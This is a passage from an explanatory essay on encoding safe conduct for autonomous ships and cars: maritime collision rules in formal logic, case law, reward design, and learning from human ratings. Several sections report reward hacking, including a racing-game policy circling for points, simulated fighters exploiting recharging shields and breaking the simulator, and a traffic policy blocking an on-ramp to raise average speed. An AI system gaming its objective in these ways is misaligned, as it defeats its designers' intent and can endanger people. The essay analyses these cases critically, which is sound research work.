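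Rule 16 requires A to take "early and substantial action". B is the stand-on vessel, and Rule 17 requires it to hold its course and speed so that A can predict where it will be. Once A is clearly not acting, B may manoeuvre, though it should avoid turning to port because A might be turning to starboard at the same time. If the ships get so close that A alone can no longer prevent a collision, B must act.

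An officer on either ship knows from this which ship should give way and roughly how. The COLREGs leave A's officer to judge what counts as early action and how large a turn counts as substantial.

### Turning prose into logic

Software needs those judgements in advance. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, write the give-way rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true of measured quantities and when. With their settings, the crossing rule is roughly:

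always (crossing for 60 s ⇒ turn of at least 20° between 60 and 135 s, and off the collision course between 60 and 210 s)

The times run from the start of the encounter. Each ship has a protected zone with a 900-metre radius. An encounter starts only when the ships are on course for their zones to overlap and are less than seven minutes apart at their relative speed.

In the example, A and B approach each other at about 17 knots, so the encounter starts when they are two nautical miles apart. A has no duty under the formula until then, although its officer could have noticed the risk up to 13 minutes earlier. A satisfies the formula if it has turned 20 degrees by the time the ships are four and three-quarter minutes from colliding. Many officers would probably not call that early. Müller and colleagues took the numbers from previous work, where they were based on knowledge of open-sea navigation.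 Another team could choose different numbers and claim just as fairly to be following Rule 16.

Because the logic is exact, it yields a robustness score that is positive when a ship keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it. The size of the score measures by how much, so a computer can search for the situations in which a ship does worst.

### Training on the encounters that go wrong

Müller and colleagues used such a search to improve reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. A policy trained on random encounters learns little about dangerous ones because they are rare. Before each round of training, their program varied how the other ship steered and searched for a case in which the current policy broke the rules, a process called falsification. It tried up to 320 times per scenario. The other ship had to obey the COLREGs,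 so that any violation was the policy's fault. They then trained the policy on the scenarios the search had produced and repeated the search.

The researchers compared three search methods with a baseline that trained on random encounters, and trained each version ten times. They tested all of them on 10,000 random encounters and on 10,000 hard ones from the searches.

| Measure | Test encounters | Baseline | Trained with falsification |
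|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the rules, all runs | random | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Kept the rules when they applied | random | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Share of runs in which they applied | random | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Reached the goal | random | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Kept the rules, all runs | hard | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |
| Kept the rules when they applied | hard | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

The figures for all runs include runs with no encounter, where a ship cannot break the encounter rules. In the runs where the rules applied, falsification helped a great deal. On the hard encounters, the baseline broke the rules almost two-thirds of the time, while the policies trained with falsification broke them a little over a quarter of the time. This test somewhat favours those policies, because the hard encounters came from their own training.

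The results on random encounters are weaker than they look. The policies trained with falsification got into more encounters, so the share of all runs with a violation fell only from 4.3% to between 3.4% and 3.7%. That difference is smaller than the typical variation between training runs, which is about one percentage point. Far fewer ships reached their goal. Some were probably just late, since a run lasts 20 minutes and the goal is about 10 kilometres away, but Müller and colleagues describe a trade-off between following the rules and reaching the goal.

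A policy can learn that breaking a rule is sometimes worth it, because training penalises violations but also rewards progress and penalises heavy use of the controls. Müller and colleagues found runs in which the ship attempted no manoeuvre and continued towards its goal despite the risk of collision. This happened more often with the baseline. Since training on the rules doesn't force the policy to follow them, they suggest adding a safeguard that blocks any action against the rules and hands over to a fallback controller with proven behaviour.

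The experiments also involved only two ships, and the ship under test always had to give way. With a third ship, obeying every rule can be impossible. A ship being overtaken must hold its course, but it must also turn if a third ship is crossing from starboard, and it cannot do both. RSS avoids this problem because its limits on acceleration all work in the same direction, so a car that obeys the strictest limit obeys the rest.

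### Good seamanship

The COLREGs leave such conflicts to the mariner's judgement. Under Rule 2, following the other rules does not excuse a crew that neglects a precaution required by the ordinary practice of seamen, and a ship may depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. Sailors call this judgement good seamanship. *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, by Verma, Varghese and colleagues, cites research in which officers describe it as being aware of the traffic as a whole and cooperating to keep it stable, which sometimes means going against a literal reading of the rules.

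Suppose A's officer notices a cluster of fishing boats ahead of B. B will soon have to turn to avoid them, perhaps towards A. A good officer would slow down early and leave B room, although the crossing rule does not mention fishing boats. An autonomous ship that waited for the encounter to last 60 seconds and then turned 20 degrees might satisfy the formula while turning into the water B needed.

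This is a serious objection to the view that rules are enough, because the rules themselves require judgement. A program that follows Rules 13 to 17 perfectly can still violate Rule 2. A defender could reply that courts have spent a long time interpreting the vague words, and that engineers can use those interpretations. One recent case tests how useful they are.

### The Ever Smart and the Alexandra 1

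Late on 11 February 2015, the container ship Ever Smart was leaving the port of Jebel Ali, in the United Arab Emirates, along a dredged channel less than 400 metres wide. The Alexandra 1, a loaded oil tanker, was waiting outside for its pilot, who was still aboard the Ever Smart. The night was clear. In the UK Supreme Court's judgment, Lords Briggs and Hamblen (2021) wrote that the ships would have been in sight of each other for about 23 minutes, each on a steady bearing from the other throughout.

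Nobody on the Ever Smart noticed the tanker Alexandra 1 until the last moment, though the pilot had warned the master about it before getting off. The Ever Smart was on the wrong side of the channel and gaining speed. The Alexandra 1's master overheard port control telling a tug to pass a mile behind a tanker. He thought the instruction was for the Ever Smart, so he did not make his usual turn towards the channel entrance. The ships collided at 23:42, with the Ever Smart doing 12.4 knots and the Alexandra 1 doing 2.4.

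The owners disagreed about whether the tanker should have given way. The crossing rules would have required it to keep clear, because the Ever Smart was on its starboard side. But Rule 9 requires a ship in a narrow channel to keep to the starboard side, and the tanker was preparing to enter one. The trial judge, Nigel Teare, held that the narrow-channel rule displaced the crossing rules, because the drafters could not have wanted conflicting duties to apply at once. He also held that the tanker was not on a definite enough course for the crossing rules to apply, because its track had varied between 81 and 127 degrees. He put 80% of the liability on the Ever Smart, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

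The UK Supreme Court's *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited (Appellant) v Nautical Challenge Ltd (Respondent)* (2021) unanimously reversed both rulings. The judges held that a wandering course does not matter if the bearing is steady. Almost any ship can measure another ship's bearing, but it may be hard to see whether that ship's course is steady. Without the crossing rules, no rule would determine which ship had to keep clear. The tanker's owners argued that good seamanship would fill that gap. The judges answered that it is safer for both ships to know which must give way than for each to do something sensible without knowing what the other will do.

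The judges distinguished three kinds of ship near a channel entrance: those passing across it, those waiting, and those on their final approach, setting their course to enter on the starboard side. The narrow-channel rule replaces the crossing rules only for ships on their final approach. The Alexandra 1 was waiting for its pilot, so it should have kept clear.

The case then went back to the trial judge, Teare (2022), who changed the split to 70:30. The Ever Smart still bore most of the liability because of its "gross" failure to keep a lookout, according to egalegal's *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd*. The exception for ships on final approach was still not entirely clear. Jackson thinks the Supreme Court reached the right result, but argues that Teare's preferred explanation of the exception inverts the court's own test.

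The case is a problem for the view that the rules are enough. It involved two ships on a clear night at a harbour entrance, a situation that Briggs and Hamblen say occurs very frequently all over the world. Experienced judges disagreed about which ship had to give way, and the final ruling came six years after the collision. An engineer who had carefully coded the English decisions in 2019 would have programmed a ship in the tanker's position not to give way, and would have had to reverse this in 2021.

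But the judges' reasoning also supports written rules. They preferred a test based on something ships can measure, and a computer can track a bearing more easily than it can judge whether another crew is "preparing" to enter a channel. They also refused to let seamanship replace a clear duty. The dispute over the rules probably did not cause the collision. If the Ever Smart's crew had kept a lookout and stayed on their own side of the channel, the ships might well have passed safely under either reading. Software that monitors continuously would have prevented the lookout failure, which was the worst of the faults.

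It would still have needed sensible numbers. The Alexandra 1's master compared his ship to "a hog on ice", and putting its engines full astern two minutes before the collision barely slowed it. Such a ship might not be able to turn 20 degrees within a fixed 75 seconds. The ship that Müller and colleagues trained cannot go slower than 5 m/s (nearly 10 knots), so its training doesn't cover what to do at 2 knots.

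### Learning the exceptions

Defenders of rules can answer that an exception is just another rule, and that a machine can learn it from examples. In *COLREG-Compliant Machine Learning for Safe and Legal Autonomous Maritime Navigation*, Treloar, Varghese and colleagues tried this with inductive logic programming. The program receives background facts and a few labelled examples, then searches for a short logical rule that fits the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. A lawyer can read the resulting rule, unlike a neural network's parameters.

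They first tested it on Rule 13, where the right answer is known. They divided the directions around a ship into 32 sectors of 11.25 degrees, numbered clockwise from the bow. An overtaking ship approaches from sectors 10 to 22 of the ship ahead. They gave the program two examples of overtaking, from sectors 12 and 22, and three counterexamples. Two of the counterexamples were just outside the overtaking range, in sectors 9 and 23, and the third had no risk of collision. The program learned that Rule 13 applies when there is a risk of collision and the approaching ship is in sectors 12 to 22.

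Treloar and colleagues call the discrepancy minor and expect more examples to fix it. That is probably right, but the error matters more than its size suggests. A ship approaching from sector 10 or 11 is overtaking and must keep clear. The learned rule would instead treat it as crossing, with the other ship on its port side, so it would hold its course and speed. The ship ahead, following the real Rule 13, would do the same.

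Their second test came from a court case between the Thomaseverett and the Esso Chittagong. The Esso Chittagong was in a narrow channel and constrained by its draught, meaning it sat too deep in the water to turn aside freely. The Thomaseverett was on its starboard side, so the Esso Chittagong would normally have had to give way. But Rule 18 gives special status to certain vessels, including those constrained by their draught, so the Thomaseverett should have let it pass. From two positive examples and one negative, the program learned that a ship with this status keeps its course and speed in a crossing encounter, even with the other ship to starboard.

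This is a real exception in readable form, but the researchers had already done the hardest part. They supplied "risk of collision" and "constrained by draught" as facts, and acknowledge that deriving either from sensor data remains to be done. They also chose examples that differed only in the feature that mattered. The test therefore shows that the method can state an exception once someone has understood the case. It is much weaker evidence that the program could find the exception among many judgments.

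The case is also hard to interpret, because accounts of it differ. Treloar and colleagues say the courts found the Thomaseverett in breach of Rule 18. In a paper with several of the same authors, Verma and colleagues say the ship was to blame under the principle of good seamanship, for impeding a vessel that was restricted in its movements while dealing with a pilot. A program taught the first account would protect ships constrained by their draught, while one taught the second might protect any ship that could not manoeuvre freely because of a pilot transfer.

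### What case law can supply

Verma and colleagues rank the COLREGs by priority by hand, using court decisions. Immediate danger comes first, followed by a vessel's special status, poor visibility, the geography of channels and traffic lanes, and finally the type of encounter. The system records which rule overrode which, so that an investigator can trace how it reached a decision after an accident.

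In one scenario from Verma and colleagues, an autonomous ship must give way to a tanker crossing from starboard. It would normally turn to starboard, but the water there is shallow, and a fishing vessel with special status is to port. The hierarchy of duties correctly gives the fishing vessel priority over the tanker. The recommended action is to slow down substantially and turn slightly to starboard. That seems sensible, but the hierarchy does not determine how much to slow down or how close to the shallows the ship may go. Verma and colleagues say their three scenarios reproduce expert decisions, but they describe no comparison with independent mariners, and they assume perfect sensors.

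Another risk is misreading the law, as their use of the Ever Smart case shows. They cite it as confirming that a ship constrained by its draught has priority over an ordinary ship under power, but the Supreme Court's summary does not mention draught, and the dispute was about the channel and crossing rules. A lawyer can find and correct this mistake because the hierarchy is written down. If a neural network had been trained on the same misreading, people might not notice until a ship acted on it.

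Learning from cases should therefore work reasonably well for situations that recur and that courts have settled, such as waiting outside a harbour. But there are few such judgments. The Ever Smart appeal was the first collision case to reach the Supreme Court, and its predecessor, the House of Lords, had last heard one almost 50 years earlier. Courts also mostly see encounters that ended badly. When an officer slows down early to give another ship room and both sail on, there is no judgment for a program to study, even though Rule 2 is meant to encourage that conduct. Treloar and colleagues would fill part of the gap by having operators override the ship in unfamiliar situations and letting the program learn from what they did. That may well help, but the ship would then be learning from people's judgement as well as from the rules.

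No collection of past cases can cover every circumstance that Rule 2 leaves open. A clear rule also doesn't help a vehicle that fails to recognise when it applies, as happened when robotaxis drove past stopped school buses. Even a machine that correctly applied every rule and exception would still have choices to make. For example, traffic law allows the car behind the cyclist either to overtake with the minimum permitted clearance or to wait a minute for the road to widen.

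## The view that the right objective can be written down

Whether a self-driving car should pass a cyclist or wait depends on how to weigh the passenger's time against a small added risk to someone else. Traffic law doesn't specify how to do this. Some engineers would therefore assign weights to time, risk and everything else that matters on a drive, and have the software choose the action with the best score.

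In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward function, a formula that produces a number after every step. It might add points for each metre travelled towards the destination and subtract points for a collision. These numbers add up to a score for the trip, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average score over many trips. Planners that compare candidate paths do the same with the signs reversed, looking for the path with the lowest total penalty. The car that drove past the man at the kerb did this when it weighed 6 points of delay against the expected penalty for cutting him off.

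### What a minute is worth

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest expressing every part of the objective in money so that the parts can be added together. Governments already put a price on small risks of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which makes a one-in-a-million risk of death a cost of $11.60. Suppose the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, or 33 cents a minute. Passing the cyclist now to save a minute is then worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 35 million chance of killing the cyclist.

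The cyclist may well find this offensive, because the sum ignores injuries and fright and lets the passenger save time by putting someone else at risk. But the cyclist can see the number and demand a different one, as with a braking limit that a regulator sets under RSS. This is the best argument for written objectives, and it holds even if the first version is wrong, because people can work out how a formula would score a bad trip before any car drives one.

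Several things people want from a drive are hard to express in a written objective. Rewarding each kilometre travelled, which seems the obvious way to reward progress, gives the same score to a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would certainly prefer the second for their own commutes. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, a day in court or time in prison, which have no common unit. A passenger may be frightened when the car brakes late, even if it was always going to stop. The people affected by a drive will also disagree about how much weight each of these things should get, whatever units the engineers choose.

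### The racing boat

Because of these difficulties, engineers usually score a proxy, which is something they can measure in place of what they want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a proxy going wrong, in the computer game CoastRunners.

In one boat-racing game, most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for completing the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the points would reflect the race, and trained a policy to maximise them. The policy steered the boat into a lagoon and drove it in circles, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

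Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting reward in a way the designers did not intend. Knox and colleagues think the term unfairly blames the learner, which has correctly optimised a flawed reward function. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues add that the points alone did not cause the problem. The boat would probably not have learned to circle on a course without a lagoon, so judging a reward function requires examining the environment where the system earns the reward. A driving score that works on one city's streets could fail on another's for the same reason.

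Fixing one loophole in an objective may just expose another. Dharna and colleagues describe researchers who rewarded simulated fighters in the game StarCraft II for damaging their enemies, including the enemies' shields. Some shields recharge, so the fighters learned to let them recover and then damage them again. After the researchers fixed this, the fighters learned to break the simulator.

The targets in CoastRunners worked as a shaping reward, which gives extra points for intermediate steps to make a hard task easier to learn. DeepMind (2020) warns that such points can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means giving points for a move to a better position and taking away the same number for moving back. If the boat had earned a point for each metre it advanced along the course and lost a point for each metre it went back, a full circle would have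 earned nothing.

Mathematics also limits how safe a proxy can be. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves this for a system that could adopt any policy, including policies that act at random with any chosen probabilities. If the proxy ranks those policies differently from the real objective, some change of policy will raise the proxy score and lower the real one. The only exception is when one of the two gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless as an objective. The proof shows that a harmful change exists, but training may never find it, and safe proxies do exist for a limited set of policies.

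### Would the formula rather crash than park?

Knox and colleagues examined how well researchers had written rewards for driving in 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to automated cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals. Thirteen clearly used shaping rewards, which encouraged behavior such as staying near the middle of the lane, avoiding lane changes or steering straight at all times. These habits usually accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

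A term for fuel cost can conflict with safety too, since accelerating out of danger burns petrol. Knox and colleagues think this is different from a term for keeping the car in the middle of its lane, because people want to save fuel, while nobody wants a centred car for its own sake. If the weight is right, the fuel term will hardly ever outweigh avoiding a collision, and people would accept the trade when it does.

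They studied ten of the papers closely. Only one had fully described its task, so they wrote to the other papers' authors to ask what their reward functions were. They then tested whether a trip that everyone agrees is better than another gets the higher total score. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

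A scoring rule can easily rank a crash above staying parked. Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points, awarded evenly along the way, and a crash loses *C* points and ends the trip. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − *C*, while a car that stays parked scores 0. If *C* is 40, crashing halfway scores 10 points more than staying parked. The designer may have thought 40 points was a severe penalty, since it cancels four kilometres of driving.

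### How many kilometres per crash?

Raising *C* to 100 fixes the order, since the crash now scores −50. It does not make the formula safe, because no real policy crashes on every trip or on none. What matters is how often a car may crash before the formula favours leaving it parked. Knox and colleagues measure this with an indifference point, the probability *p* of a successful trip at which taking the gamble scores the same on average as staying parked:

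score of parking = *p* × score of success + (1 − *p*) × score of crash

In the example this becomes 0 = 100*p* + (1 − *p*)(50 − *C*), so there are *p*/(1 − *p*) = (*C* − 50)/100 successful trips for every crash. Each successful trip covers 10 km and each crash comes after 5 km. The distance per crash at the indifference point is therefore

10 × (*C* − 50)/100 + 5 = *C*/10 km.

With *C* at 100, a car could crash every 10 km, or on two trips out of three, and still score as well as one that stayed parked.

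To allow no more than one crash per 800,000 km, the designer needs a *C* of 8 million, or 80,000 times the reward for a perfect trip. That standard is strict but not absurd. The human drivers whom Teoh and colleagues compared with Waymo had a police-reportable crash about once every 400,000 km, which corresponds to a *C* of 4 million. Few people would arrive at either number by picking a penalty that sounded heavy.

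Knox and colleagues ran the same calculation on the nine published reward functions and compared the results with American crash statistics. As a very low standard, they used the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers, which they estimated by multiplying the age group's crash rate by 37. Even the strictest of the nine functions would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as that.

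One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, so road-safety standards do not really apply to it. The calculation also gives late rewards the same weight as early ones, although nearly all the papers discounted later rewards in training. Neither point seems likely to change the result for formulas that miss the standard by a factor of thousands. But these were research projects from before 2021, so the audit is not evidence about what Waymo or its rivals optimise today.

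The audit suggests why designers keep such numbers. All eight teams that described their design process had worked by trial and error, training a policy, watching it drive and adjusting the weights until the driving looked acceptable. A crash penalty can pass this inspection because the policy happens to crash rarely on the test roads, but it may still be far too small for roads where nobody has tried the policy.

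### A penalty large enough to stop the car

Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. A policy drives terribly at the start of training. Suppose it crashes once per kilometre. With *C* at 8 million, it earns 10 points and loses 8 million per kilometre, so staying parked scores far better. If it improves a thousandfold, to one crash per 1,000 km, it earns 10,000 points between crashes and still loses 8 million at each one. Parking remains the best choice until the policy can drive 800,000 km per crash, but a parked car gets no practice. Training can therefore settle on never moving, because that does score higher than the policy's current driving.

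Knox and colleagues propose two solutions. Engineers can begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or they can set the true penalty at the level people want but start training with a smaller one. The smaller penalty keeps the learner driving, and it rises to the full amount as the policy improves. Training ends with the true formula, so the smaller early penalty no longer affects which policy is best. This is sensible, though Knox and colleagues left it to later researchers to show that it works in practice.

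Crashes would still be rare enough to make training difficult. A thousand simulated trips of 10 km each add up to 10,000 km. Over that distance, a car that crashes once per 800,000 km has only about a 1 in 80 chance of crashing, and a car twice as dangerous has a 1 in 40 chance. Usually neither would crash during training, so the results would give no basis for preferring the safer one. Searching for dangerous encounters, as Müller and colleagues did for ships, produces more failures to learn from. The alternative is to go back to penalising a proxy that occurs more often than crashes, such as passing too close.

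### Repairing a formula with comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), replaces some of the trial and error with a procedure called preference-based reward repair. A person writes a reward function as best they can, and the method learns a correction to add to it.

One of its four test problems involved a fleet of automated cars on a simulated motorway with other traffic. The aim was to keep traffic flowing, and the written score was average speed. A policy trained on that score used the automated cars to block an on-ramp. Vehicles on the ramp could not join, which presumably left the motorway clearer for those already on it.

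The repair method pairs recordings of this policy with recordings of a reference policy, which in the traffic problem had learned from a few demonstrations of human driving. Someone chooses the better run in each pair. A neural network then learns how many points to add or subtract at each step so that the corrected totals agree with those choices. The method trains a new policy on the corrected score, then repeats the process.

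Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues connect scores with choices through a standard formula in which the probability of preferring one run to another is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the first run's score minus the second's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run with the ramp blocked scores 30 and a run with it open scores 25, but people prefer the open run 88% of the time. The formula gives 88% when Δ is 2, so the correction has to move the open run from 5 points behind to 2 points ahead.

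It could do so by adding 7 points to the open run or subtracting 7 from the blocked one. The method favours subtracting, on the assumption that reward hacking usually happens because a formula gives something too many points. It also tries to leave the score unchanged on pairs the original formula already ranked correctly. Both tendencies weaken over successive rounds, in case the formula was wrong in some other way.

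In three of the problems, which concerned pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a toy gardening task, the method beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. In the traffic problem, the repaired policy also did better than the reference policy, but learning a reward from preferences alone, with no written formula, worked about as well. The traffic result is therefore good evidence that comparisons can remove this kind of reward hacking, but weak evidence that starting from a written formula helps.

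In these experiments, the researchers generated the choices from a hidden reward function that they treated as the true objective, with some random noise, instead of collecting them from people. Real people might miss the queue on the ramp in a recording that shows the motorway moving well. Comparisons of this kind also resemble the test of preference order more than the test of indifference. They can teach a system that crashing is worse than staying parked, but if everybody always chooses the parked car, nobody can tell from their choices whether *C* should be 100 or 8 million.

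### Rewards that depend on reputation

A formula can also leave out ordinary courtesy, which is hard to score in advance. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the reward for the task by a "reputation" between 0 and 1, which falls when the car breaks a norm.

The written norms cover safety and law. If the policy chooses an action that they forbid, the software carries out the nearest permitted action instead. A separate model learns unwritten norms from recorded driving, such as how sharply people accelerate. The car can break these, but its reputation drops according to how far it strays. With each step of good behaviour, the reputation *w* then rises by

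α(e^*w* − 1) + 0.001

until it is back to 1. The increase is smallest when *w* is near zero, so a serious offence takes longer to live down. The designer chooses α. At 0.5 a car needs 15 good steps to recover completely from zero, and at 0.1 it needs 45. Penalties work in the other direction and can double when the car's reputation is at zero.

Varys and colleagues tested this at a simulated junction where the car had to give way to a vehicle crossing from the north. The task rewarded speed. Each step lasted about a tenth of a second. A deviation of more than 1 km/h from the learned norms reduced the car's reputation to zero.

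| Driver | Steps to finish | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human drivers | 217–225 | gave way, then accelerated normally |
| Both kinds of norm, α = 0.1 | about 225 | much like the simulated drivers |
| Written norms only | about 150 | accelerated abruptly to avoid having to wait |
| Learned norms only | about 160 | slowed, then crossed without giving way |

The car with only written norms obeyed the rules but drove in a way that most passengers would hate. The car with only learned norms accelerated like the simulated drivers, but it treated giving way like any other custom, which it could break for enough reward. It failed partly because the researchers had switched off the simulator's safety rules and crash detection for that version. The comparison still shows why a designer might want some norms to limit the reward and others to override it.

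A statistical test found no significant difference between the trajectories of the full system and those of the simulated drivers (*p* = 0.42), but this does not show that they drive alike. The "human" drivers came from a standard traffic model with varied speeds and accelerations, so the car learned that model's driving behavior, and only at one junction.

The method also has its own trade-off, set by α. With α at 0.5 or 10, the car finished in about 200 steps, because it could break a norm and then recover. Varys and colleagues show the same effect in a small grid world where the learned norm is to keep off the lawn. When recovery took four steps, the most direct route across the grass scored 86 and the route around it scored 67. Cutting a smaller corner still scored higher than going around until recovery took nine steps. They chose α by trying several values until the behaviour looked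 right, which is again trial and error, though α has a fairly clear meaning.

Reputation would help with courtesy that appears in the recordings, but it would not help the cyclist if many recorded drivers squeeze past at the legal minimum distance, because the system accepts any lawful behaviour found in the data. Varys and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish antisocial from social behaviour when both are legal.

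### High marks for plans that the car never finishes

A sensible formula can still fail if engineers apply it to the wrong thing. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) reported such a case in *Beyond the Benchmark* after adapting a published planner to a different car and city.

The planner draws a path for the next few seconds. The car follows only about the first half-second of it, and then the planner draws a new path from the car's new position. Zhu and colleagues first trained the planner to imitate human driving, using part of a 13.2 km downtown recording and keeping the rest for tests. They then used reinforcement learning with a trajectory reward, which scores each complete path on criteria including collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort.

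The open-loop test scored the planner's paths on recorded scenes without driving them. In the closed-loop test, the planner drove through 90 simulated events of four seconds each, and its earlier choices determined what it faced next. A video model generated what the camera would see.

| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
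| After imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then trajectory reward | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then reward for the executed drive | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

Training on the trajectory reward produced the best plans on paper but the worst driving. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues held the camera images fixed and varied only the car's speed as reported to the planner. The first part of each planned path was on average 0.64 m/s faster than the reported speed after imitation, and 0.70 m/s faster after training on the trajectory reward.

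The reward had almost no effect on this because it barely depends on the first half-second. When the researchers made that part of recorded human paths 1 m/s faster and left the rest unchanged, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average. But the car drives only the first half-second of each plan, and the next plan starts from the slightly higher speed and can add to it again. If nothing slowed the car, seven plans in a row that each added 0.70 m/s would add nearly 5 m/s, or about 18 km/h. Most of the gain in the open-loop score came from comfort on paths that the car never completed.

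The fall in success from 84.4% to 78.1% is only about six events out of 90, and half of the events were ones where the published planner had failed in open loop. The other road users followed their recorded movements and could not react. Bad luck is still an unlikely explanation, given the speed measurements and the fall in success to 62.6% on their own events when Zhu and colleagues skipped imitation and applied the trajectory reward directly to the published planner. But the problem does not arise everywhere, since on another benchmark the trajectory reward raised success slightly, from 88.3% to 89.6%.

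To fix this, they score the drive that results when the car repeatedly makes a new plan and follows the first part of it. In training, they keep the recorded camera images and update only the car's own motion, which takes 0.9 seconds per run, compared with 17 seconds when a model generates the video. They also give a lower reward to plans whose initial change of speed is outside the range of human drivers in similar conditions. Most of the improvement came from scoring the executed drive, which raised success to 94.4% without the comparison with human drivers.

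The formula still makes an odd trade-off between progress and safety. Its most serious terms, such as collisions, multiply the rest of the score and can reduce it to zero. The rest is a weighted average in which progress has a weight of 5/16. A plan that stands still and gets full marks on everything else therefore scores 11/16, while a plan that makes full progress scores 1 if all goes well and 0 if it causes a serious collision. By Knox and colleagues' indifference test, moving scores higher on average than standing still as long as the chance of that collision is below 5/16, or about 31%, on a single plan a few seconds long. The score's designers may not have intended this, since they built it to compare plans on recorded scenes, where each plan either hits something or doesn't. The weights are public, so anyone planning to train a car on them can calculate this trade-off first.

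## The view that machines should learn from human judgement

Some researchers would train machines on what people do or approve of, instead of trying to write the objective down, because people can often judge behaviour they couldn't specify in advance. Most people could watch two recordings of a car behind a cyclist, one where it squeezes past and one where it waits, and say which they prefer, though hardly anyone could say what chance of a collision is acceptable to save a few seconds. Ships' officers likewise tend to recognise good seamanship more easily than they can define it.

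Engineers can train a network to copy recorded human driving, or train it on people's ratings of possible paths. They can also start from a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images and text and can describe a scene and reason about it in words. This approach relies on the general knowledge the model learned from text. Many recent systems combine these methods.

### Copying recorded driving

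Imitation learning uses recordings that pair the camera images from each moment with the path the driver took next. A neural network predicts a path from the images, and training adjusts the network to reduce the distance between its path and the driver's. Nobody has to specify how much a minute of delay matters, because the recorded paths already reflect the drivers' own trade-offs.

Distance from the path a human driver took is a poor guide when several paths are good. Suppose a box is lying in the road, and half the recorded drivers pass 2 metres to its left and half pass 2 metres to its right. The single path with the smallest average squared distance from theirs goes straight through the box. Planners can avoid this by proposing several paths with a probability for each, but many tests still compare the result with the one path the driver took.

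Imitation also copies people's faults. A driver who regularly squeezes past cyclists would teach a car to do the same. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving model, treats imitation as only a proxy for what the driver was trying to achieve. A recording can show that she left a cyclist a metre, but not whether she thought that was enough or wasn't paying attention.

Recordings also contain few of the moments that matter most. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe a search through 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for rare and difficult situations. Software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers rejected about 70% of what it found, leaving roughly one mile in 3,000. A network could match human drivers on almost every recorded mile and still respond wrongly when someone falls off a scooter in front of the car.

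### Marks out of ten

Waymo deliberately collected clips of rare driving situations and asked people for ratings on them. Its public dataset has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, including roadworks, animals on the road and cyclists losing control. Some clips come from cars that were driving themselves, so a network trained to copy the driving in them would partly be copying Waymo's software, and the human judgement comes mainly from the ratings.

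A rater first finds the earliest moment in a clip when the critical event is visible. A prediction model then generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows these to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The rater chooses three, including at least one good response. Each path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults.

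A new planner then gets a Rater Feedback Score, which depends on how close its path is to the rated ones. At about 40 km/h or more, a path gets the full rating if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways of a rated path after three seconds. After five seconds the tolerances are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. At lower speeds they shrink, to half these values near walking pace. Outside the tolerance, the score is

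rating × 0.1^(*m* − 1)

where *m* is the error divided by the tolerance, in whichever direction that ratio is larger. Suppose a planner's path is 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10 after three seconds, but within tolerance after five. It scores 3.2 at the first check and 10 at the second, for an average of 6.6. The planner gets credit for the rated path that gives it the most points, and no final score can be lower than 4.

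This method gives credit for any response the raters liked, even if the recorded driver did something else. One entry in Waymo's 2025 public competition was among the closest to the recorded paths but scored well below most others on the ratings. Training on the ratings seems to help. Poutine, a model that used the rater score as its reward, scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, whose reward was closeness to the recorded path, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues credit the choice of reward for much of Poutine's advantage, but the two models also learned from different data.

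If raters gave 10 points to a path that passes 1.5 metres from the cyclist, the tolerance could let a path that passes half a metre from her get 10 too. Waymo could add a check for close passes, but Xu and colleagues point out that such checks require someone to mark the position of every hazard, which is hard with something like a flock of birds.

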